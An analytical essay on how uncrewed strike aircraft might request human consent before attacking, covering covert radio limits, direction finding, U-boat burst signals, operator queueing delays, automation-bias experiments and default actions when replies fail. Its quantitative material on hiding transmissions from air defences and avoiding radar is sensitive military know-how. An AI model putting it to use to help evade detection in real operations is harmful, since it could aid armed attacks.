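Here ε is a small number that the sender chooses. The sender can meet this condition while sending a number of bits proportional to √n. If the number of bits grows any faster, then as n increases, either the defender becomes almost certain to detect the signal or the intended receiver can't decode it reliably. Sending at a higher rate and repeating the message doesn't avoid this limit. Neither does spread spectrum, the old military technique of spreading a signal thinly over a wide band, although a wider band supplies more channel uses.

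The original theorem gives the rate of growth but not the number of bits. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, derived the exact constant for one version of the problem. For large n, the greatest number of hidden bits, B, is approximately:

B ≈ (N_d / N_o) × √(δn) / ln 2

If both receivers get the signal equally strongly, N_d is the noise at the defender's receiver and N_o is the noise at the operator's. δ limits how much the transmission may change the statistics of the defender's measurements. Setting δ to 0.02 guarantees that α + β is at least 0.9.

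Suppose the two receivers in the illustrative mission are equally noisy and the aircraft uses a 10-megahertz band. The 200-bit code then needs about 960,000 channel uses, which take 0.05 seconds. The track report takes 5 seconds. The image is 2,000 times as large as the code, so it needs 4 million times as many channel uses and takes about 53 hours.

The problem gets worse as the aircraft nears the target, because the defender receives a stronger signal than the operator does. Suppose the operator is 330 km from the target, directly behind the aircraft, and the defender's receiver is beside the target. Both have the same kind of antenna, and the aircraft transmits equally in all directions. The time needed to send a hidden message then rises with the fourth power of the ratio of the operator's distance from the aircraft to the defender's.

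| Illustrative request point | Distance to the operator | Time to send the 200-bit code undetected | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 180 km | 0.1 seconds | 520 seconds |
| 60 km | 270 km | 20 seconds | 160 seconds |
| 30 km | 300 km | 480 seconds | 40 seconds |

At 30 km, even the shortest request would take twelve times as long as the aircraft has left. These times depend heavily on the antenna. An antenna that favoured the operator over the defender by a factor of 100 would cut every time in the table by a factor of 10,000, and the code would again take about 0.05 seconds at 30 km.

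### What the law assumes

The square-root law assumes a very capable defender who knows exactly when and in what band the aircraft might transmit, how strong the noise is and how the aircraft constructs its signals. The defender lacks only a secret that the aircraft and operator agreed on beforehand. In one scheme that Bash and colleagues describe, this secret is longer than the message. The overview *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) notes that the secret is unnecessary when the intended receiver has a better channel than the defender. Close to a defended target, the defender is more likely to have the better channel.

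Real defenders know less than the result assumes. If they can't tell how strong the noise should be, because other transmitters come and go or the signal fades unpredictably, a small extra signal is harder to notice. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude such cases from their result, and say the number of hidden bits might then grow in direct proportion to n. Their result does cover background signals that a defender can recognise and subtract, but then only the error left over from the subtraction helps to hide the aircraft. If that error is as strong as the receiver's own noise, the number of hidden bits doubles.

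Other assumptions favour the aircraft. The defender in the original theorem listens but doesn't jam. The proofs also use idealised signals that resemble pure noise, whereas practical radio pulses have regular features. Bash and colleagues note that a receiver sampling faster than the theorem assumes could exploit these features, and they left that problem for later work.

A defender may also not know when to listen. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) divides time into T slots and lets the sender secretly choose one. The defender must watch every slot, and the noisiest of many empty slots will be well above average by chance. To avoid constant false alarms, the defender must raise the detection threshold, which lets the sender use more power.

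The gain is modest because the number of hidden bits grows with √(n log T) instead of √n. Going from a thousand possible slots to a million increases it by only about 40 per cent. In the illustrative mission, the 520 seconds after the 150 km point contain about 5,200 slots of 0.1 seconds, and the square root of the natural logarithm of 5,200 is about 3. Surprise might therefore let the aircraft send roughly three times as many hidden bits, though the theorem doesn't fix the exact multiple. The extra bits would help with a code but would be far too few to hide an image.

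### Recent work on hidden links from aircraft

Research on hidden links from uncrewed aircraft has moved from single messages to planning whole flights. In *Energy-Efficient UAV Covert Communications via Metaheuristic Optimization*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone sending data to a ground receiver while several hostile receivers listened, jammed and pooled their measurements. The drone had only their approximate locations. Two search algorithms chose its route, height and transmit power to maximize the data delivered per joule, including the energy used for flying. Both did better than a more conventional method while staying within the detection limit.

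The limit in this simulation applies to the total signal reaching all the hostile receivers, so several weak intercepts can add up to a detection even if no single receiver would detect the signal alone. This matters near a defended area, where there may be many receivers. But the simulation tests detection separately in each time slot. A defender who combined measurements from several slots could do better, for the same reason that the square-root law becomes stricter over time. An aircraft flying towards a release point also has much less freedom than the simulated drone to choose a route that suits its radio.

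Noise can also hide a transmission. Nguyen and Ha (2025), in *UAV-Assisted Downlink Satellite Covert Communication*, modelled a drone that jams a listener so that a satellite can send a hidden message to someone on the ground. The drone transmits openly, so an aircraft trying to stay hidden would need something else to make the noise, and the noise might itself warn the defenders.

*Integrated Sensing and Covert Communication In Low-Altitude Networks* (2026) points to a more basic difficulty: the clear line of sight that gives drones good coverage also exposes their links to attack. These studies rely on mathematical models and simulations, so they show what might be possible if their assumptions hold, but don't establish that a fast jet could send an image from near an air defence site without detection.

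### From an alert to a track

Defenders who detect a burst with one receiver may learn only that something transmitted on a certain frequency at a certain time, not where the aircraft is. If many radios are in use nearby, they may not know that this burst matters.

A receiver can find a signal's bearing, the direction it came from, by comparing the signal at several antennas. A one-degree error puts the bearing line off by about 2.6 km when the aircraft is 150 km away, and by about 0.5 km at 30 km. A single bearing from the ground doesn't give the distance.

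The defenders can locate the transmitter by crossing bearings from two separate places or by comparing the times at which the burst reached several receivers. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so comparing times requires very accurate clocks at the receivers. The defenders also have to establish that all the receivers picked up the same burst, and share the measurements quickly.

Defenders need measurements over time to track where an aircraft is going. At 250 metres per second, the illustrative aircraft flies 15 km in the minute after a burst. If it could have turned in any direction, it might be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square kilometres. The defenders can narrow that down considerably if they guess that it is heading for the launcher. A longer transmission reveals more about its course, because the aircraft moves 2 km during an 8-second image but only one metre during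 a 4-millisecond code. Lzqham and Zanker warned that defenders could track an aircraft by its radar or jammer transmissions. Live video creates a similar risk, though it is usually transmitted at lower power.

An alert or a bearing can still be enough if it helps another sensor find the aircraft. Suppose the illustrative radar detects the aircraft at 40 km when searching the full circle. With a bearing, its operators can search only a 10-degree sector and spend 36 times as long on each direction. If the radar combines all the extra echoes perfectly, its range increases by the fourth root of 36, to about 98 km. A burst at 60 km could then lead to detection by a radar that would otherwise have missed the aircraft. Real radars gain less, and some can't stop rotating to look in one direction.

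The timing of the burst affects how much of this the defenders can complete. After a burst at 30 km, they have a stronger signal but only 40 seconds before weapons release. That may be too short if the receiver operators, radar operators and missile crew have to pass messages by voice, whereas an automated network might need only a few seconds. The aircraft is still at risk after weapons release, until it flies out of range.

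### The U-boats' short signals

German submarines in the Second World War faced a similar conflict between hiding and reporting. A U-boat that found a convoy had to break radio silence so that others could join the attack. According to the US Navy history *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence*, headquarters ordered the first boat that made contact to send beacon signals to guide the others there.

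German U-boats used short signals from a codebook to limit the danger of transmitting. Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Kurzsignale on German U-boats* describes four-letter groups that stood for whole sentences about the enemy, the boat's position and course, or the weather. An important reason for adopting them was Allied high-frequency direction finding, which measured the bearing of a radio signal. Older direction finders needed about a minute because an operator had to turn an antenna by hand. Newer equipment showed the bearing on a screen almost immediately, so short signals no longer gave reliable protection.

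The US Navy began taking bearings from shore in January 1941, with seven stations in the Atlantic area, and put direction finders on ships the following year. By the end of the war, more than forty American, British and Canadian stations were contributing bearings. When one station heard a signal, it could alert the others by landline and radio. A ship escorting a convoy was close to the boat reporting the convoy, and could steam along the bearing to force the boat to dive.

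In an order of 10 August 1943, the German command put the error of Allied bearings at 50 to 60 miles, but warned that aircraft made up for it by searching the area with radar. It told crews to stay submerged for several hours after transmitting if they were in danger of a surprise attack, and to send their reports when the enemy had already discovered them, since a transmission then gave away much less. The same reasoning applies to an uncrewed aircraft that a radar is already tracking.

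Transmissions could also reveal who was sending. The US Navy measured the dots and dashes in recordings to recognise individual radio operators by their keying. It photographed signals at high speed to identify transmitters by the characteristics of their power supplies.

### Kurier

The Germans' most advanced answer was Kurier, an automatic burst system that they began testing at sea in 1944. An operator set the message on a drum with 85 levers, and a rotating arm read them in 340 milliseconds, according to *kurier kurzsignal system* (2007). According to the US Navy history, Kurier sent about ten letters at 600 words a minute, which would take roughly 0.2 seconds at five letters a word. The 340 milliseconds may include the starting pulses that alerted the receiver. An operator keying by hand at 20 words a minute would need about six seconds to send ten letters.

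The Allies never got a bearing on a Kurier signal. *The Kurier Problem* (Blois, 1947), a US Navy memorandum, treated recognising a burst, receiving it and finding its direction as separate technical problems. By the last winter of the war, the Allies could intercept some bursts, with difficulty, because they knew the frequency schedule, but they still had no way to find the direction. Blois judged that both interception and direction finding would have been hopeless if the Germans had changed to a secret schedule.

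The Navy then tried to locate bursts from the difference in their arrival times at widely separated stations. Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the method between New Jersey and Maryland in 1945 and concluded that it could be useful but would sometimes produce large errors. A later specification required a radio link to carry timing signals between stations, accurate to within one microsecond. In November 1947, Blois wrote that the Navy's equipment left it little better prepared against Kurier than it had been in January 1945.

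This is the strongest historical evidence that shortening a transmission can defeat direction finding even when the enemy knows that the system exists. But the Germans had fitted Kurier to only about a dozen boats and never brought it into full service, so the Allies had few signals to study and no chance to adapt in combat. Its success also depended on the receivers of the time. A modern digital receiver can record a wide band continuously and calculate the direction of a burst after it has ended. A burst lasting a third of a second is long enough if the signal is strong enough.

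The radio conditions were different too. U-boats used high frequencies that bounce off the upper atmosphere, so stations thousands of kilometres away could hear them, but with large errors in direction. An aircraft's datalink signal usually travels in a straight line, so fewer stations can receive it, but those within range can measure its direction more accurately. A U-boat could also dive after transmitting and wait out a search for several hours. An aircraft can turn away or fly lower, but it can't wait that long.

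The biggest difference is what the messages had to achieve. Ten letters contain at most 47 bits, less than a quarter of the illustrative coded request. They were enough because an experienced captain had already seen and identified the convoy, so headquarters only needed to know where it was. An equally short message from the uncrewed aircraft would leave the operator relying on the software for the judgement that the captain used to make.

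## How long the reply takes

In the illustrative mission, a usable reply has to arrive within 40 seconds of a request sent from 30 km, or within 160 seconds of one sent from 60 km. The radio signals take very little of that time. Most of it is spent waiting for someone to be free, and then for that person to read, think and consult.

### The latency budget

A latency budget lists how long each step of the exchange takes. The first step, transmission, takes 8 seconds if the illustrative aircraft sends a still image over its slower link.

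The signal then travels at the speed of light. Over a direct link, it reaches an operator 300 km away in a thousandth of a second. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at a height of about 35,800 km. The path up to the satellite and down to the ground is therefore at least 71,600 km, which takes the signal about 0.24 seconds. The reply takes as long again, so the round trip takes about half a second, in which the aircraft flies 125 metres. If the ground station has to use a second satellite to reach an operator on another continent, the round trip doubles to about a second.

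Relay and decryption add a delay that depends on the equipment. A modern computer decrypts a short message almost instantly, but the message may have to wait on a shared network or pass from one military network to another. Software also has to check that the message is complete and genuine. The illustrative budget allows a total of 3 seconds for these steps in both directions.

The request then waits until an operator is free. The operator has to work out which aircraft sent it and from where, read the evidence and decide.

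The reply can be as short as the coded request, because it only has to identify the target and give the answer. The silent aircraft can't acknowledge the reply, so the ground station may send several copies. If each copy independently has an 80 per cent chance of getting through, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of three will. Sending them a second apart adds at most 2 seconds.

| Step | Illustrative time |
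|---|---|
| Sending a still image at 50 kilobits per second | 8 seconds |
| Signal travel through one satellite, both ways | 0.5 seconds |
| Relay, decryption and checks, both ways | 3 seconds |
| Waiting for a free operator | 30 seconds |
| Reading the evidence and deciding | 30 seconds |
| Total | 71.5 seconds |

The aircraft flies almost 18 km in 71.5 seconds. The operator takes 60 of those seconds, so a link a hundred times faster would only reduce the total to about 64 seconds. Both totals are for an operator who decides alone. Calling a lawyer or a senior commander would add the time needed to reach that person and explain the case.

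### Waiting for a free operator

The 30-second wait in the budget comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, NASA researchers Saephan and Sadler (2025) applied the theory's simplest standard model to a pilot on the ground who manages several air taxis and makes all their radio calls. The same model can describe an operator who answers requests from several combat aircraft.

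In the model, requests arrive randomly and independently. Decision times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. One operator answers all the requests, and the queue can grow to any length. A further assumption for the illustrative mission is that the operator answers requests in the order they arrive.

Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive per second, and μ the average number that a busy operator can decide per second. Then:

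Mean total time = 1 / (μ − λ)

The total includes the wait and the decision. If decisions average 30 seconds, μ is 1/30. If a request arrives every 60 seconds on average, λ is 1/60, and the mean total time is 60 seconds. The operator is idle half the time, yet the average request waits 30 seconds, because requests sometimes arrive close together. If requests become 50 per cent more frequent, arriving every 40 seconds on average, the mean total time doubles to 120 seconds and the mean wait triples to 90.

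The average matters less to the aircraft than the chance of getting an answer in time. Under these assumptions, if W is the mean total time, the chance of an answer within t seconds is:

Chance = 1 − e^(−t/W)

| Illustrative average gap between requests | Share of time the operator is busy | Mean total time | Chance of a reply before release, from 30 km | Chance from 60 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
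| 160 seconds | 19% | 37 seconds | 66% | 99% |
| 60 seconds | 50% | 60 seconds | 49% | 93% |
| 40 seconds | 75% | 120 seconds | 28% | 74% |

From 150 km, the chance is above 98 per cent in every row. Even an operator with no other requests to handle would answer within 40 seconds only 74 per cent of the time, because some decisions take longer than that.

These figures exclude the time for transmission, travel and relay. Adding the budget's 11.5 seconds for these lowers the chance in the middle row from 49 to 38 per cent at 30 km, but only from 93 to 92 per cent at 60 km, so the speed of the link matters most to an aircraft that asks late.

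Consultation can delay replies far more than a slow link does, because it holds up the other requests too. Suppose one decision in three needs a one-minute call to a lawyer, and the operator stays on the line. The average decision then takes 50 seconds instead of 30. With a request every 60 seconds, the formula gives a mean total time of 300 seconds. The chance of a reply before release falls to 12 per cent for a request made from 30 km and 41 per cent for one made from 60 km.

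A second trained operator sharing the queue would bring the mean back down to about 60 seconds, even with the calls. In this example, that saves four minutes, compared with eight seconds for the hundredfold faster link.

Spare operators have a drawback, though. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which people managing several uncrewed aircraft performed worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time or less than 40 per cent. At one request every 40 seconds, the illustrative operator is above the upper limit. At one every 160 seconds, the operator is well below the lower limit and may react slowly for lack of anything to do.

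The model's assumptions are wrong in ways that partly offset each other. Real decision times may be more regular than its exponential pattern, in which the standard deviation, a measure of spread, equals the average. The radio exchanges that Saephan and Sadler timed averaged 14.6 seconds when a pilot managed four aircraft, with a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds. If the illustrative operator's decisions were equally regular, the average wait at one request a minute would fall from 30 seconds to about 17.

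But requests may not arrive independently. Aircraft attacking together are likely to reach their request points at about the same time, and if four requests arrive at once, the operator will answer the last after two minutes on average. The model also keeps a request in the queue after its aircraft has passed the release point. Unless software removes these expired requests or puts the most urgent first, the operator will spend time on them.

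### Measured delays

The X-45A tests have no published response time, so the best public figures come from simulators. The exchanges that Saephan and Sadler timed are close to a minimum for getting permission by voice. Twelve licensed pilots each managed either four or twelve simulated air taxis along San Francisco Bay. They asked controllers for clearance to depart, land or cross controlled airspace, and reported when they had left it. Saephan and Sadler timed a clearance from the start of the pilot's request until the pilot had repeated back the controller's answer.

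The 1,075 exchanges analysed averaged about 14 seconds. Both sides knew the wording in advance, and the controller did not have to examine a picture or weigh harm to civilians. Even so, the pilots often used the wrong call sign or frequency, and in two further cases the controller never responded. With twelve aircraft, the pilots rated their workload close to the top of the scale.

A decision about an attack took much longer in an older experiment, reported in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008). Twelve people, nine of them serving or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the participants changed routes and schedules when something unexpected happened, and in most versions of the display they also had to command the drones to arm and fire.

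A drone that needed attention waited 81.5 seconds on average for a solution once a participant had turned to it. When two or more drones needed help at once, the average wait in the queue was 35 seconds. The longest delays, averaging 263.7 seconds, occurred when participants hadn't noticed that a drone needed anything. In some of these cases, the participant had forgotten to arm and fire, so the drone circled near its target waiting for a command.

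These figures are better for showing proportions than for predicting actual delays, because the simulation ran several times faster than real time, many of the tasks involved replanning a route, only three people used each version of the display, and the delays varied enormously. The time before operators noticed a problem made up 63 per cent of the waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. An alarm should help, since a request for consent arrives at a definite moment, unlike a drone's gradual drift off schedule. But an alarm only signals that a request exists, and an operator absorbed in another attack may still not take it in.

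One version of the display highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to avoid them. Participants who had it became fixated on perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones and built up longer queues. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. That shortened the delays, but Cummings and Mitchell estimated that the remaining delays still cut by 36 per cent the number of drones one person could manage.

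The experiment also included a simulated superior officer, who could allow a later attack time. Cummings and Mitchell programmed the officer to approve almost every request made 15 minutes before the deadline and none made at the deadline, because they thought real commanders would behave similarly. If they were right, an operator who has to consult someone gains time by asking early and is also more likely to get approval.

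### Consent under time pressure

A timely reply is useful only if the person answering would have refused a bad request. Most controlled experiments on whether people refuse bad requests date from roughly 2000 to 2010, before modern AI recognition software.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied automation that proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it, which is called management by consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction combined incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did worst when the automation did more than they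 expected.

Wesley Olson, then a US Air Force major, gave an example of such a surprise in a staff college paper, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2000). When a pilot selects a new runway, some flight computers delete the height limits the pilot entered for the descent. He wrote that pilots often don't check for the deletion because they have no reason to expect it. A cluttered display can also hide a problem. In one simulator study he describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information needed to detect an error still missed it.

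The equivalent for an armed aircraft might be an operator who approves an attack on a launcher without noticing that the software has chosen a larger weapon. The aircraft would then carry out an attack that the operator had not knowingly approved.

Olson's paper also summarises research on decisions under time pressure. As time runs short, people use less information or examine it less thoroughly, give more weight to the sources they consider most important, and tend to stick to one strategy. An operator with 40 seconds may therefore study the vehicle in the middle of the picture and barely look at the house near the edge.

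Distrusting the software doesn't necessarily help. In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots were worse at detecting conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. He attributed the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' inability to predict what it would do. This suggests that designers should show operators exactly what the system will do if they say yes.

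In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a decision much closer to weapons release. The US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight to a newly discovered target. After about 90 minutes of training, 64 engineering students chose which missile to redirect, using a printed table of missiles, targets and remaining decision times. Each student made one choice with the computer's ranking of the candidates and one without it.

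The students decided significantly faster with the ranking (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand experiments), but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. For half of them, Cummings and Guerlain added intelligence that the computer's formula couldn't include and that made its first choice wrong. These students gave significantly more wrong answers than those who received a correct recommendation (p = 0.024), although they had the information they needed to reject the computer's choice.

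Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer despite evidence against it. The students took about as long whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so a supervisor couldn't have used response time to tell the two groups apart. Cummings and Guerlain left recommendations out of their next prototype, which only listed the missiles that could reach the target. Students choosing from a sheet of paper are a weak guide to how officers would behave in combat, but the experiment isolates the effect of a bad recommendation.

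Consent may still be better than the alternatives. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed experiments by Ruff and colleagues from 2002 and 2004, in which people supervised up to four simulated drones. Participants who had to approve the automation's proposals performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more than those who could only veto them. But the operator has to answer every proposal, and can run out of time as the number of aircraft grows. For a mission against air defences, the review put one person's limit at about five combat drones.

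The review also describes a warning from Dunlap and colleagues (2006), who tested teams of four, six and eight combat drones. Their operators got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and under the higher levels of automation they approved more attacks on objects that weren't targets. The operators could always refuse, but they stopped using that power carefully because the software had so often been right.

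Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied how people use automated help when time is short in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Sixteen participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions. In one of their two sessions, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to start again. The time pressure doubled the odds of their using the computer's automatic matching (95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.16 to 3.42).

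The participants' overall performance didn't change significantly, perhaps because the automation made up for the lost time. The highest scorer under pressure accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then improved one part of it. Other participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Software can help a hurried person considerably if its answer is sound and the person has time to correct it.

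The recognition software on a modern aircraft should make fewer mistakes than the aids in these experiments. That would reduce bad requests, but it could also make the operator worse at catching those that remain. If one request in a thousand is for a false launcher, rather than one in ten, the operator may approve requests for months without finding a reason to refuse, and so have less reason to look carefully.

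### Pilots who command drones

The operator may be a fighter pilot who is also flying their own aircraft. The US Air Force plans for F-22 pilots to be the first to control its new drone wingmen from the air. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that the number of drones per pilot is still unclear, with past proposals ranging from three to eight.

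On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in real time. He warned that with the planned network of drones and sensors, "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Cropsey wants designers to reduce this complexity to a simple set of choices, so that deciding to use lethal force becomes "largely intuitive" for the person in the fight.

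His warning carries weight because his office is buying the drones, but he gave no measurements. The problem isn't new. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) describes a similar warning from Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute think tank.

In the queueing model, a pilot could quickly fall behind. If each illustrative drone sends a request every eight minutes on average, three drones produce a request every 160 seconds and eight produce one every minute. If flying and fighting take up half the pilot's attention, a 30-second decision takes 60 seconds. With three drones, the average time to a reply, including the wait in the queue, is then 96 seconds. With eight drones, requests arrive as fast as the pilot can answer them, and the queue grows without limit.

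The drones' requests are also likely to come when the pilot is busiest. Olson notes in a staff college paper that cockpit automation tends to reduce pilots' workload during the cruise, when it is already low, and increase it during departure and arrival, when it is high. A pilot leading an attack could have little to do for an hour and then receive several requests while avoiding missiles. An operator on the ground has no aircraft to fly, but is further away and may depend on a link that the enemy can jam.

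Cropsey wants the decision to be intuitive, and a display that shows one target, one recommendation and one button would be quicker to use. But the pilot can't object to a detail that the software has left out, just as with a cropped image. A simple display is safer if it shows the main reason to refuse, such as people near the target, beside the recommendation.

### When a fast yes stops being a judgement

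The US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons has pointed out that an operator can have complete control of a weapon but exercise little judgement. Its example, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), was an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes". The delegation added that people can also put their judgement into automation beforehand. The first point is hard to dispute, and it means that requiring consent doesn't guarantee that anyone has thought about the attack.

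The time an operator needs to judge a request depends on how long they have been watching the target. An operator who has watched a launcher for an hour may need two seconds to approve an attack on it, and one who has just sat down may need several minutes. No particular number of seconds therefore separates a judgement from a reflex, and a better test is whether the operator would have noticed a good reason to refuse, and would then have refused.

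An operator's record of approvals doesn't show whether they assess each request. If 98 of every 100 requests are sound, someone who approves all of them without reading any will be right 98 per cent of the time. Only the responses to the two unsound requests provide evidence of checking. Trainers could collect more of it by adding false requests to exercises and counting how many the operator refuses at reply times of 10, 40 and 160 seconds.

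The queueing model counts every answer as a success. It assumes exponentially distributed decision times averaging 30 seconds, so about 15 per cent of decisions take less than five seconds, which is barely enough time to look at a picture. The 49 per cent chance of a reply from 30 km therefore includes some quick answers from operators who hardly looked.

Very short deadlines have contributed to deaths. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that the system was in a mode that gave operators about 15 seconds to veto an attack. They also blame confusing and often incorrect displays and a lack of training, so extra time by itself might not have saved the aircraft. If the system had needed an operator's consent to fire, hesitation would at least have prevented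 the attack.

Supporters of short deadlines can argue that most of the thinking should happen before the request arrives. Staff can study the area, mark the schools and hospitals, agree with a lawyer how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and show the operator what the expected launcher looks like from the air. When the request comes, they only have to settle what remains unknown. If preparation cuts the illustrative decision from 30 seconds to 10, and requests arrive once a minute, the mean total time falls to 12 seconds. The chance of a reply before release from 30 km rises from 49 to 96 per cent.

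This is a good argument, and armed forces rely on the same principle when they rehearse an attack. Boussemart and colleagues thought their participants would have coped better with the sudden change of orders if they had experienced one before. But training has limits. Olson and Sarter's participants were Boeing 757 pilots and still missed conflicts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

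Preparation also creates expectations. Olson describes pilots who check their instruments mainly to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect, and so overlook anything else it does. An operator who has spent the morning studying pictures of a launcher is ready to recognise one, but may also mistake a crane in a blurred picture for a launcher. Confirmation bias of this kind contributed to the Kabul strike.

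A short decision is easiest to defend when the remaining question is narrow and the request contains the evidence to answer it. Suppose staff have already identified the launcher in this example in a fenced yard, and the operator only has to check whether anyone has entered since the last photograph. With a clear picture of the whole yard, ten seconds might be enough. If the launcher has moved overnight to a street that nobody has studied, the operator has to identify the vehicle, look for people and judge the danger to nearby houses within the same 40 seconds.

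## What the aircraft does when no answer comes

In the illustrative mission, an operator who receives one request a minute has about an even chance of answering in time when the aircraft asks from 30 km. The aircraft would therefore use its default action in about half of those attacks, so planners can't treat the default as a rule for rare emergencies. That default could be to abandon the attack, circle and ask again, switch to a previously approved target, or strike because nobody has forbidden it.

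### Why silence is ambiguous

If the aircraft receives no answer, its request may never have reached the ground, it may be waiting for a busy operator, or the operator's reply may have been lost. A hill, a broken radio or an enemy jammer could have stopped either message. The aircraft cannot distinguish between these cases from the lack of a reply alone.

The length of the silence is a clue, though a weak one. Suppose one illustrative request in ten never arrives, and the ground station's three copies of each reply all fail 0.8 per cent of the time. With one request a minute and the queueing model's average of 60 seconds for an answer, the likely reasons for silence change as the aircraft waits:

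| Illustrative time without an answer | Request never arrived | Operator hasn't answered yet | Reply never arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 18% | 82% | Under 1% |
| 160 seconds | 59% | 37% | 4% |

The aircraft would do better to keep waiting after 40 seconds without an answer, but to ask again after 160. Both choices depend on the assumed failure rate, and a jammer can change the actual rate without the aircraft detecting it. If half of all requests failed, there would already be a 66 per cent chance after 40 seconds that the request had been lost.

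The ground station could send an automatic receipt as soon as a request arrives, which would confirm that the request got through without requiring another transmission from the aircraft. If no receipt arrives, either the request or the receipt could have been lost. The operator has a similar problem, because a silent aircraft doesn't acknowledge the answer. An operator who approves a request and then reconsiders can send a cancellation but can't know whether it arrived.

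A safety rule that ends a flight when contact is lost can destroy a missile over a harmless fault on the ground. In a British test in California in October 2002, a Storm Shadow air-launched cruise missile was fired under a rule that ended the flight if contact failed for more than four seconds. According to FlightGlobal's *MBDA looking at improvements including battle damage assessment capability*, the test range's transmitter drifted off its frequency and broke contact, so the missile climbed, lost control and crashed. The team kept the rule for the repeat test because changing it would have taken weeks, and that firing succeeded in January 2003. The rule made sense on a test range, where a missile out of control could kill someone.

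### Four defaults

The same failure can have very different results under each default.

| Default | Request never arrives | Reply never arrives | Operator is slow | What an enemy gains by blocking the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the attack | The target survives, and the operator may not know about it | A yes has no effect, and a no would have had the same result | A yes arrives after the aircraft has turned away | The target survives |
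| Circle and ask again | The next request may get through | The operator can repeat the answer | The extra time may be enough | The aircraft stays near the defences and transmits again |
| Turn to a target approved earlier | The aircraft attacks the earlier target | The aircraft attacks the earlier target, even if the answer was yes | A yes arrives for a target the aircraft has left | The attack moves elsewhere |
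| Strike unless vetoed | The attack proceeds although nobody has seen the evidence | The attack proceeds even if the operator said no | The attack proceeds while the operator is still deciding | The target gets no protection, but nobody can stop a mistake |

The simplest rule is to abandon the attack, but planners also need a rule for late answers. If approval arrives ten seconds after the aircraft has turned away, software that accepts it might send the aircraft back to attack on old evidence. Planners can avoid this by making every request expire when the aircraft breaks off.

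If the aircraft turns to an earlier target, the attack still rests on a human decision, but this default suits only targets that would have qualified for prior authorisation anyway. An enemy could also use jamming to divert attacks from a valuable launcher to something it minds losing less.

If the aircraft will attack unless the operator vetoes it, a lost request is more dangerous than a slow operator, because nobody on the ground knows an attack is about to happen. Designers could reduce this danger by letting the attack proceed only after the aircraft receives confirmation that the operator has the evidence. This would prevent an attack when the request is lost, but the aircraft would still attack if the operator's veto failed to reach it.

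An aircraft can also combine defaults. In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer, imagined small reconnaissance drones that lose contact because of jamming. They keep searching areas programmed before launch. If they find a listed target, they fly back towards where they lost contact, then on towards the operator until they can report it. Corbett's example doesn't require the drones to attack anything. A jet could retreat and report in the same way, but it would then have to approach the target again.

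### The cost of a second pass

The answer has to arrive before the illustrative aircraft reaches its release point, 20 km from the target. The practical deadline is earlier because the aircraft needs room to turn. At 250 metres per second in a 60-degree bank, its turn radius is about 3.7 km. If it starts turning at 20 km, it comes within 16.7 km of the target before it heads away.

To stay at least 20 km from the target, the aircraft would have to start turning at about 23.4 km. If it asked at 30 km, it would then have only 26 seconds to wait for an answer instead of 40. To keep the full 40 seconds, planners have to accept that an aborted attack brings the aircraft closer to the target than the release point.

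Suppose the aircraft turns away at 20 km, flies back out to 60 km, turns again and makes a second approach to the release point. The loop adds about 103 km and 412 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. In that time, a truck moving at 15 metres per second can travel 6.2 km. A forward-facing camera will also lose sight of the target while the aircraft flies away, so the second approach may begin with another search.

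The illustrative radar can detect the aircraft head-on within 40 km of the target. The second pass doubles the time the aircraft spends inside that range, from about three and a half minutes to about seven. Each half-turn also exposes the aircraft's more reflective side to the radar, which might therefore detect it even during the outer turn, 60 km away.

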